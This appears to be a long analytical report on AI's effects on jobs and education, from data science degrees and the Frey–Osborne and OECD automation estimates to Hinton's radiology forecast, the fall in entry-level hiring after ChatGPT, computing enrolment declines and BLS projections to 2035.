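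Bain's forecast of too few data engineers and too many data scientists could come true even if the total number of data jobs grows as expected. A student who chose a course that taught statistics but not how to build data pipelines would then struggle to find work in a growing field. French technology workers were in a similar position after the dot-com boom, with jobs in an expanding industry but the wrong skills for its next stage.

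Data science graduates also compete with people from many other subjects. World of Taxonomy's *SOC 2018 15-2051 to CIP 2020*, a copy of the official table that links subjects to occupations, lists 35 fields that lead to data science jobs, including general mathematics, computer science and bioinformatics. In 1998 GAO criticised the Commerce Department for comparing computing jobs with computing degrees alone. The same objection applies to counting only the 35,000 data science majors, who are a small part of the supply.

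### Is there a glut?

Jobs and pay since 2023 do not suggest a glut of data scientists. Their number grew by 36% between May 2023 and May 2025, and their median pay rose by 11%, while consumer prices rose by about 6%. Pay at the 10th percentile, where a surplus of beginners should show first, rose by 10%, from $61,070 to $67,240.

The shortage of the early 2010s seems to have passed, though. Average pay, which high earners pull upwards, rose by only 6.5% over the same two years, hardly faster than prices. Some of the growth in jobs may come from employers getting used to the new category. These figures cover everyone in the occupation, so they leave out graduates who never found a data science job.

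In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 34.6% between 2025 and 2035, against 3.5% for all jobs. The previous projection, published in the agency's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), was 33.5%, or 82,500 new jobs. The agency expects data scientists to be among the ten fastest-growing occupations in the country, which counts against claims that the field is finished.

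But a projection of jobs cannot rule out a surplus of graduates. BLS assumes the labour market will be in balance in the target year, so its method cannot project a surplus or a shortage. Its projections also assume technology will advance at about its historical pace, which is a large assumption for data scientists, who write code and build models.

The number of openings is more useful to a student than the growth rate. In the 2024–34 edition, BLS expected about 23,400 openings a year. Only about 8,250 are new jobs, and the rest replace people who leave the occupation. If undergraduates take four years and graduate students two, the 80,000 students would produce roughly 31,000 graduates a year, about 8,750 with bachelor's degrees and 22,500 with master's degrees.

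That is more than the expected openings, even without counting anyone from the other 30 or so subjects. The comparison overstates the problem, because part-time students take longer, some students drop out, and many graduates will become market researchers, financial analysts or software developers, which are reasonable uses of the degree. Still, the entry route can be crowded even with a 34.6% growth rate, and universities that advertise the growth seldom mention the crowding.

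### Prompt engineers

The job title "prompt engineer" had a much shorter life. Companies began to advertise for prompt engineers, who write and test instructions for AI models, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some adverts offered six-figure salaries. Courses appeared within months, including one that Vanderbilt University put on the online platform Coursera in 2023.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, in *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete*, that searches for prompt engineer jobs on Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30. In a survey for Microsoft, companies ranked the job second from last among the new roles they were considering. Models had become better at inferring what people wanted, and companies were teaching ordinary staff to write prompts. The skill kept some of its value, but few employers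 needed a specialist.

Data scientist was also a new title in 2011, with high pay and no official category, and students could not have known from early adverts that it would last. The difference for students was how much they had to commit before finding out. Someone who took a prompt-writing course in 2023 lost a few weeks and perhaps a small fee. If a university had started a four-year degree in response to the 2023 adverts, its first students would have graduated in 2028 at the earliest.

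## Early forecasts of jobs lost to AI, 2013 to 2022

While universities were opening data science degrees to meet a predicted shortage, researchers were asking which jobs the same technology would destroy. The best-known forecast, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Students who believed it had to consider whether an occupation would still exist when they finished training for it.

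### How 70 labels became 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne, both at Oxford, built on Blinder's list of jobs that companies could move abroad. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read official task descriptions for 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt surest about. They marked an occupation 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

They then took nine ratings for every occupation from O\*NET, the government database that Blinder had used. The ratings cover three kinds of ability that they expected computers to lack for some time: handling objects in awkward settings, creativity and social skill. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings relate to the labels. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a score, f, and converted it into a probability:

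probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. High-risk occupations held 47% of the 138 million jobs in their study, or about 65 million.

To test the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, the model rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. So the labels fitted the ratings consistently, but the test can't show that the labels were right.

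Frey and Osborne claimed less with their 47% figure than the public debate assumed. They estimated the share of 2010 jobs that might become technically possible to automate over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance.

Frey and Osborne's ranking put most transport, office and factory work at high risk, and most work in management, healthcare, education, engineering and science at low risk. Occupations with higher pay and more educated workers tended to be at lower risk, so a student could reasonably have taken the study as a reason to get a degree. Their reasoning about creative work has been the least accurate. They thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next few decades, but AI systems now write prose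 and code.

### Why OECD researchers got 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% worked with neither.

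Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey of individual workers' tasks. They matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the American respondents and estimated how the probability varied with each person's tasks, education and other characteristics. Then they predicted a new probability for every respondent, in the United States and 20 other countries. Only 9% of American jobs had a probability above 70%. The average for all 21 countries was also 9%, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. The share was 14% in a later OECD study of 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

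Arntz and colleagues started from the same expert labels as the 47% estimate, so the gap between 47% and their 9% does not come from a disagreement about the technology. If the experts misjudged what computers could do, both figures are wrong. The 70% cut-off also exaggerates the gap. The task-based method moved many jobs towards the middle of the scale, and a job that drops from 75% to 65% leaves the high-risk group even though its estimated risk has barely changed. Face-to-face contact may not protect a job, since customers can decide to shop online.

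Both studies ranked jobs by what machines could do. Later measures of AI exposure (the extent to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks) have the same limit.

### Hinton's advice on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, made a much more specific forecast about radiology, one of the occupations that seemed safe. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that he said it would take ten years at most.

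Radiologists have one of the longest training periods of any occupation. In the United States they spend four years in medical school and then five or six in residency, which is paid hospital training. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would have finished in 2025 or 2026, at about the end of Hinton's ten years, and would have wasted that time if his forecast was right.

Hospitals did not take his advice. In 2026 they offered 1,478 residency places in radiology, 5% more than the year before (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). About 1,240 of these were in diagnostic radiology, the branch that mainly reads scans. Programmes filled 97.6% of the diagnostic places (RT Medical, *Match Day 2026*, 2026), compared with 93.5% of places across all specialties (NRMP, *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers*, 2026).

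Students may be losing interest in diagnostic radiology. The number of applicants fell from a peak of 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026. The peak came seven years after Hinton spoke, so if he put students off, the effect had worn off by then. The fall since 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and may reflect renewed worry about AI. But applicant counts don't show why students apply or don't, and Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, said only that the hype "may discourage" medical students.

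Even so, there were 1.4 applicants for each diagnostic place, and only about 30 places stayed empty. The number of places therefore limits the supply of radiologists much more than students' fears do. Radiology places grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025, compared with 69% for all specialties, according to Marit Health. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage partly to stagnant residency funding.

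Radiology programmes offered roughly 1,000 places a year in the late 2010s. If they had followed Hinton's advice and admitted nobody for five years, the country would have trained about 5,000 fewer radiologists, equal to about one in seven of the 37,000 who were treating patients in 2019. Making up the shortfall would have taken until the 2030s.

Employers had 7,469 radiology jobs advertised in May 2026, and 1,470 of these had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay also rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000, according to a survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), which summarises an article by Deena Mousa, gives a lower average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over those ten years, so most of the long-run increase was inflation. The 9% rise in a single year is better evidence that employers can't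 find enough radiologists.

### Why demand for radiologists held up

Hinton's technical claim was closer to the truth than his advice. AI models have outperformed radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, according to Slashdot. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. But radiologists spend just 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, teach, and in some cases carry out procedures.

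If AI had halved the time radiologists spend on images, each would have saved 18% of the working day, and a hospital with a constant case load would have needed 18% fewer of them. But radiology case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A hospital with that growth would have needed slightly more radiologists than before (0.82 × 1.25 ≈ 1.03).

In practice AI saved much less time than that. Marit Health, citing a study in a radiology journal, reports that the average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the 25% rise in case loads unless radiologists worked more days or the case-load figure also reflects how demanding each scan is. Either way, there is no sign of a large gain in reading speed.

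The tools are part of the reason. Models lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when hospitals used them on patients unlike those in the training data, and only 48% of radiologists used AI. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remark in person, points out that each tool answers a narrow question, so somebody still has to know which one to use. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow down radiologists, who must work out which findings are false.

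Cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. If AI lets each radiologist read 25% more scans, and doctors respond by ordering 25% more, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Economists call such a strong response the Jevons paradox. This effect probably explains little of what happened before 2024, since radiologists were not reading any faster. An ageing population and wider health insurance are more likely reasons for the extra scans, although AI also made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

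Rules on payment and liability changed slowly too. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a cancer. According to a company report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), payment affects which tools hospitals buy, and hospitals were buying AI to handle more scans with the radiologists they had.

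### What newer AI changes

Newer systems weaken some of these explanations. Tools built on language models can write parts of the radiologist's report, so they save time outside image reading. Rad AI, for example, sells software that drafts the conclusions, and its co-founder says this saves radiologists close to an hour per shift. The company expects its reporting tools to reach 20% of the American market, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). If both claims are right and a shift lasts ten hours, that would add about 2% to the country's reading capacity. That is small compared with the growth in scans, but it comes from one product that does one part of the job.

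As AI does more of the scan reading and report writing, the number of radiologists will depend more on how many extra scans doctors order and on the rule that a doctor must make the final reading. A government can change a payment rule much faster than a student can finish ten years of training. ACR's *Crossing the Finish Line* projects that the workforce will grow by about 21% by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at recent rates, while imaging grows by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of scan. At those rates the shortage would last for decades, but it would end much sooner if each radiologist could read many more scans.

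### Handel's check on the occupations named as at risk

Writers may have chosen radiology as an example because it is memorable. In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 other occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples. He compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with official projections and with their growth in the previous decade.

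| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
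| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

Earlier computing had little effect on ten of the 27 occupations, including truck drivers and translators. Combined employment in those ten grew by 13.9%, about twice as fast as employment overall. Employment in the other 17 grew by only 2.7%, and Handel attributed the steep declines in some of them mostly to older causes, such as caller ID and "do not call" lists for telemarketers and offshoring for programmers.

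The official projection for all 27 occupations together was 33.6 million jobs, close to the actual 33.5 million, but only because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out.

Handel's study is good evidence that AI had not caused mass job losses by 2018, but weaker evidence about the forecasts themselves. He measured the occupations against a 47% fall in employment over 20 years, which is more than Frey and Osborne had claimed. For the years after 2019 he had only official projections, which assume steady technological progress. He also noted in 2022 that AI-written code often failed or needed human changes, a weakness that diminished quickly over the next few years. He was more accurate about radiology, judging that large-scale replacement would be "far from realized by 2026".

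### Wrong or early?

Some of these forecasts may still come true. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs to about 2033, so the jobs that survived until 2022 do not refute their forecast. Hinton's shorter deadline of ten years ended in November 2026, when hospitals were offering more radiology places than ever. He was wrong about the date but may still be right that AI will do most of the work in radiology.

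The case of radiology is also less useful to students considering other occupations than it seems. A doctor must sign off a scan before public insurers will pay for it, but no such rule protects translators or junior programmers. Christoph Herpfer, a health economist at the University of Virginia, draws a reassuring lesson from radiology, but says it applies only if AI cannot do all of a job's tasks.

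For someone choosing a career, when demand will change matters as much as whether it will rise or fall. A student who ignored Hinton in 2016 and qualified in 2025 entered radiology, one of the best-paid specialties in medicine, and will have benefited even if demand falls in 2035. A student who starts medical school in 2026 will qualify in about 2035, and Hinton's wrong forecast for 2021 is a poor guide to what hospitals will need then.

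## Graduates and enrolment since generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Frey and Osborne ranked whole occupations by their risk of automation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have found the largest changes within occupations, where workers in their early twenties have done much worse than older colleagues. Many of those young workers chose their degrees during a hiring boom that ended before they graduated.

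### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers then asked how far the first number is below where it would be if it had kept pace with the second:

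shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Almost half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of jobs lost, although news reports sometimes treat it that way. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

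The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay changed little. ProMarket describes a similar pattern in Sweden, where the change in departures among workers aged 22 to 25 was about a quarter as large as the fall in hiring. Swedish employers must generally dismiss their newest staff first, which gives them another reason to cut hiring rather than dismiss people.

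Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the model, but not where they mostly use it for help with their own work. A general slump in white-collar hiring would not obviously produce that difference, so it is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline.

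Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations, using online résumés and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, and they employed about 16% of workers in the sample.

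Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The result held in a comparison of juniors with seniors inside the same firm, so a problem that affected juniors and seniors equally can't explain it. Slower hiring again accounted for most of the fall.

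Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. They couldn't test this directly, but if they are right and firms overestimated AI, some of the hiring could return.

### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

Official data show a much smaller gap than the ADP records. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey estimate has a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise, so it is consistent with no effect by 2024. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed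 occupations. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the ADP gap has widened since.

By June 2026 the ADP gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 points, but it halved to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates. If graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is the better estimate. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These data can't show which explanation is right.

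In *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found little change in the occupations of young computer science graduates. Most still worked in computing and mathematical occupations in 2023 and 2024, and their share was less than one percentage point lower than before the pandemic. They also cite a study by Frank and colleagues in which graduates with degrees highly exposed to AI found jobs faster and earned more after ChatGPT's launch. They note that some graduates may stay unemployed while waiting for a job in their field, which would not show up in a table of occupations.

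The Bureau of Labor Statistics has flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), their combined employment fell by 0.2%, or about 20,000 jobs, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The 0.2% figure covers workers of all ages, so even a large fall in hiring of beginners would barely affect it.

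### Pandemic hiring, interest rates and record graduate numbers

Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the two groups to about their 2018–19 relative position by November 2022. The end of the pandemic hiring surge can explain that part of the fall, but not the 17 points since.

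Higher interest rates probably helped to start the slump, so they might explain the rest of it too. Replying to this argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect overall employment but find that they poorly explain the fall in entry-level hiring. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the 18-point gap. However, the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries such as construction, so they may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software companies. The stronger argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

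Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may find it harder to train beginners they rarely see. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment in online profiles and job adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with ADP's records and still found a link, so the result seems to depend on the data.

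Hollingsworth and Forster also report that the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. More graduates competing for the same jobs would raise unemployment. But on its own, a larger supply should also increase the number of young people employed, probably at lower pay, and that number fell in exposed occupations. The payroll gap is also about the same size when computer occupations are excluded. The growth in graduates is therefore a good explanation for some of the unemployment among computing graduates, but a poor one for the payroll gap.

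AI, or employers' expectations of it, has probably reduced entry-level hiring since 2022. The available estimates are too far apart to say by how much.

### What the 7.1% unemployment rate covers

The Associated Press analysis by Hollingsworth and Forster puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at around 7.1%. This group has 362,000 people, so it must include several graduating classes, not only the class of 2026. The rate also doesn't cover all software developers. If everyone in the group were working or looking for work, 7.1% would be about 26,000 people.

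Official unemployment statistics also count graduates as employed if they have taken any job while they look for a better one. Damia Sargent finished a computer science degree at Neumont University in Utah in 2026 and works as a cashier at a fast-food restaurant while looking for a job as a web developer, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

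Colleges told Hollingsworth and Forster that most of their computing graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at smaller companies outside the technology industry. Jack Zemke of Tulane University sent hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff. He later moved to an AI start-up.

### How far enrolment has fallen

The best figures on enrolment come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects records from nearly all American colleges. The table shows the year-on-year change in the number of students taking computer and information sciences.

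| Term | Undergraduates at four-year colleges | Undergraduates at colleges that mostly award associate degrees | Two-year colleges | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | −3.6% | | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% | |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | | −12.3% | −10.4% |

News reports have mixed up the columns. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the 8.4% fall at four-year colleges with the 3.6% from the second column, so the decline appears to have more than doubled in a few months. The decline at four-year colleges hardly changed between the two terms. MarketWatch reports an 11% fall for 2025, but for a narrower group of computer science programmes with 206,442 students. The National Student Clearinghouse counts about 606,000 four-year undergraduates in the whole field.

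The 8.1% and 8.4% declines largely overlap because both terms belong to the same academic year, so adding them would count much of the same decline twice. The fall 2025 and fall 2026 declines can be combined. If the preliminary fall 2026 figure holds, four-year enrolment that term is about 531,000, roughly a fifth below fall 2024 (0.919 × 0.876 ≈ 0.805).

The new figure could change in the final count, which is due in January 2027. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) uses only colleges that have reported consistently, and *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) puts the share of institutions included at about 46%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so a general shortage of students is not the cause.

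Some of the decline comes from students who start computing and then leave. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, 85.0% of computer science bachelor's students who entered college in fall 2024 returned for a second fall, compared with 93.1% in engineering. Computer science had the lowest share of the ten largest fields.

### International students

Graduate enrolment figures are a poor guide to what American students think of computing. The number of international graduate students fell 5.9% in 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), and was down 4.3% in spring 2026 from a year earlier, according to its *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) attributes the drop to student visa disruption and cancelled federal research funding, and links it to the decline in computer science. New limits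 on federal loans to graduate students took effect in 2026 and may also have reduced master's enrolment.

Visa policy can't explain much of the decline in computing undergraduates. The number of international undergraduates rose 3.2% in fall 2025, while the number of undergraduates in computing fell 8.1%. International students made up only 13% of computer science undergraduates at the departments the Computing Research Association surveyed in 2025.

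International graduates also have a harder time finding work. Many of the small companies now hiring have never sponsored H-1B visas, and the Trump administration wants to raise the fee to more than $100,000.

### Students left computing, but not AI-exposed subjects

Many students have moved to subjects that are also highly exposed to AI. The Washington Post's *Fewer students choose computer science* reports that the number of engineering majors rose 7.3% in fall 2025, with mechanical engineering up 11% and electrical engineering up 14%. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that enrolment in the most exposed group of degrees, which includes engineering and computing, was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017.

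In *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, Light (2026), an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, collected course descriptions and class sizes from 1,019 American colleges. He measured exposure by matching the tasks that courses teach, such as analysing data or writing essays, to ratings of what language models can do. He then checked whether students had moved away from the most exposed fields.

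Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, enrolment shifted slightly away from fields more exposed to AI. A difference in exposure about as large as that between skilled trades and computer science was associated with a fall in enrolment of about 1.5%. The shift was strongest at research universities. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports Light's finding that computer science enrolment fell in 2025–26, and his warning that this does not prove AI was the cause.

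Counts of majors may also exaggerate the loss of interest in computing, because they leave out non-majors who take computing courses. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors is shrinking, but the department is teaching more students from other subjects, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026).

### Are students reacting to current conditions again?

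Students seem to have responded late, as the cobweb model predicts. Software job adverts peaked in early 2022. At the research departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, the number of new computer science majors peaked at 23,712 in 2024, then fell by 12.9% in 2025. Total enrolment fell by 4.1% while the number of degrees was still rising, the same sequence as after 2000.

Students seem to be responding to news about computing jobs in particular. They are not simply following current pay, since Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI earn the most. They are also not avoiding everything that AI might do, since engineering is growing. Polling by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup found that 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their degree because of AI and 16% had changed their field, but it did not show which way they moved.

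A few students may be looking ahead, as students do in Ryoo and Rosen's model. Gavin O'Malley, who chose mechanical engineering at Rice University, told The Washington Post that competition from other students was probably the largest factor in his choice. But if many students make the same choice at once, mechanical engineering will be crowded when they graduate in about 2029.

### Leaving too early, or reading the market correctly

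Students may be leaving computing too early, because someone who began a degree in fall 2026 will look for work in about 2030, in a smaller graduating class. Students who avoided computing in 2004 missed several years of growth in software jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation also allows for junior hiring to recover if firms cut it because of exaggerated expectations. Firms that hire no beginners eventually run short of experienced staff, as Tracy Camp, the head of the Computing Research Association, has warned the industry. Neumont's chief executive, Aaron Reed, also expects falling enrolment to create a shortage of graduates, although he has an interest in recruiting students.

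The opposite view is that employers will permanently need fewer beginners. Experienced technology workers also lost earnings after 2001, whereas employment of older workers in occupations exposed to AI has grown since 2022. Companies may use AI for the simple, easily checked work that beginners used to do while they learned. If so, demand for software could recover without helping new graduates much. Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane, says companies now want graduates who can skip the junior developer role. The gap has widened since 2025, long after the pandemic surge, which favours this view.

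Several kinds of data would help to tell the two apart.

| What to watch | If the slump is temporary | If the change is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, as interest rates fall | Recovers | Stays low |
| Junior jobs at firms that adopted AI early | Catch up with those at other firms | Stay lower, and other firms make similar cuts |
| Starting pay in computing, relative to other graduates, once classes shrink | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
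| Pay of developers with a few years' experience | Rises, and firms train beginners again | Stays flat because AI does more of their work too |

Researchers can already track the first two rows with payroll records and résumés. The third will take longer because degree numbers will probably not fall much before 2028, so students choosing a subject now will have to decide without that evidence.

The decline so far is modest in either case. New computer science majors in 2025 were still 19% above their 2020 level, and the loss of a fifth of four-year students came after the number of recent graduates had tripled. Another halving of new majors, like the one after 2000, would be much harder to justify on present evidence.

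### The cost to graduates and colleges

Sargent, the Neumont graduate working as a cashier, owes $96,000. She received a brochure from the college in 2022 and enrolled in 2023, after the hiring slump had begun. Her case is extreme, since she owes more than four times as much as UNC Charlotte expects its AI graduates to owe.

After the dot-com bust, the Swedish computing graduates in Liu's study mostly recovered by moving into other industries. Today's graduates may find that harder, because hiring of young people has slowed in many other office occupations.

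Colleges that expanded computer science now have buildings and staff for more students than are enrolling. The number of undergraduate computer science majors at the University of Michigan rose from 748 in 2013 to 2,503 in 2023, and MarketWatch reports that enrolment is now down 48%. Dartmouth College planned a $200 million building extension for computer science during the boom. The extension opened in 2022, a year after the number of majors peaked at 263. By 2026 the number had fallen to 212.

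Colleges can lose students faster than they can cut staff. Professors at several colleges told MarketWatch (2026) that their departments had rushed to hire when interest peaked around 2023 and now had too many instructors. Departments that relied on temporary teachers can shrink, but a college can't easily move tenured computer scientists to another subject. Light (2024), in *Student Demand and the Supply of College Courses*, found that American universities adjust their courses slowly when demand changes, and most slowly in fields that are losing students.

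Enrolments in computer science courses at Williams College in Massachusetts fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, so the college no longer has to turn away as many students from its introductory courses. Northwestern doubled its computer science staff during the boom, but it has found enough students from other subjects to keep them busy and is trying to hire three more professors.

A specialised college has fewer students in other subjects. Neumont had about 500 students when Sargent enrolled. It renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and became Neumont University again in 2025.

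## How forecasters, colleges and governments are planning for AI, 2025 to 2026

Forecasters, colleges and governments have to plan for students who will graduate in about 2030, although nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the main American forecast, its projections for 2025 to 2035, on 27 August 2026.

### The official projections to 2035

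The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million jobs, after growing by 10.9% in the previous decade. It expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%, mainly because digital tools and AI are spreading through the economy. It expects office and administrative occupations to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other group, partly because of AI.

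As in earlier projections, BLS assumed that technology would advance at about its historical pace. It warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

Even a large increase in productivity might not change the employment projections of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), because its model assumes full employment. If AI added an extra 1% a year to output per worker in every industry, each worker would produce about 10% more after ten years. In the model, the economy would then produce about 10% more with the same number of workers, and employment in each industry would stay the same. The projections would change only if AI raised productivity faster in some industries than in others. BLS has no data for estimating those differences, and it considered guesses too speculative to include.

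The Bureau of Labor Statistics can also adjust its projections for individual occupations, but it does so conservatively and only where it sees convincing evidence. Most of its AI-related changes have been in computing, law, the arts and media, and business, sales and office work, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this caution with two past decisions. In the 2010s, BLS chose not to lower its projections for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. In the early 2000s, it did account for digital cameras, projecting that the number of people who process photographs would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014.

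BLS correctly projected a decline in photo processors before it showed up in its data, but the projected fall of 23.6% would have left about 66,000, and the number actually fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. Cautious adjustments work well when a technology arrives slowly, as self-driving trucks have, but they are too small when it arrives quickly, even if the forecaster anticipated it.

The forecast for software developers is the most important test for students. BLS projected 303,700 more developers between 2023 and 2033, an increase of 17.9%. It reasoned that AI would make developers more productive but that cheaper software would increase demand, and it found no clear evidence that the productivity gains would outweigh the added demand. That judgement relied on information available in June 2024, before most of the payroll evidence about young workers existed. A student who started a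 degree because of it that autumn will graduate in about 2028.

BLS now replaces its projections every year, which limits how long a wrong forecast of demand goes uncorrected. This helps new students most, because students halfway through a degree can't change course as easily. The projections don't correct the other two kinds of error. They can't show that too many students are entering a field, and a college can't tell from an employment total what to teach.

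### Ranking occupations by exposure to AI

Along with the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a guide to which occupations AI could affect. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how BLS staff sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure groups.

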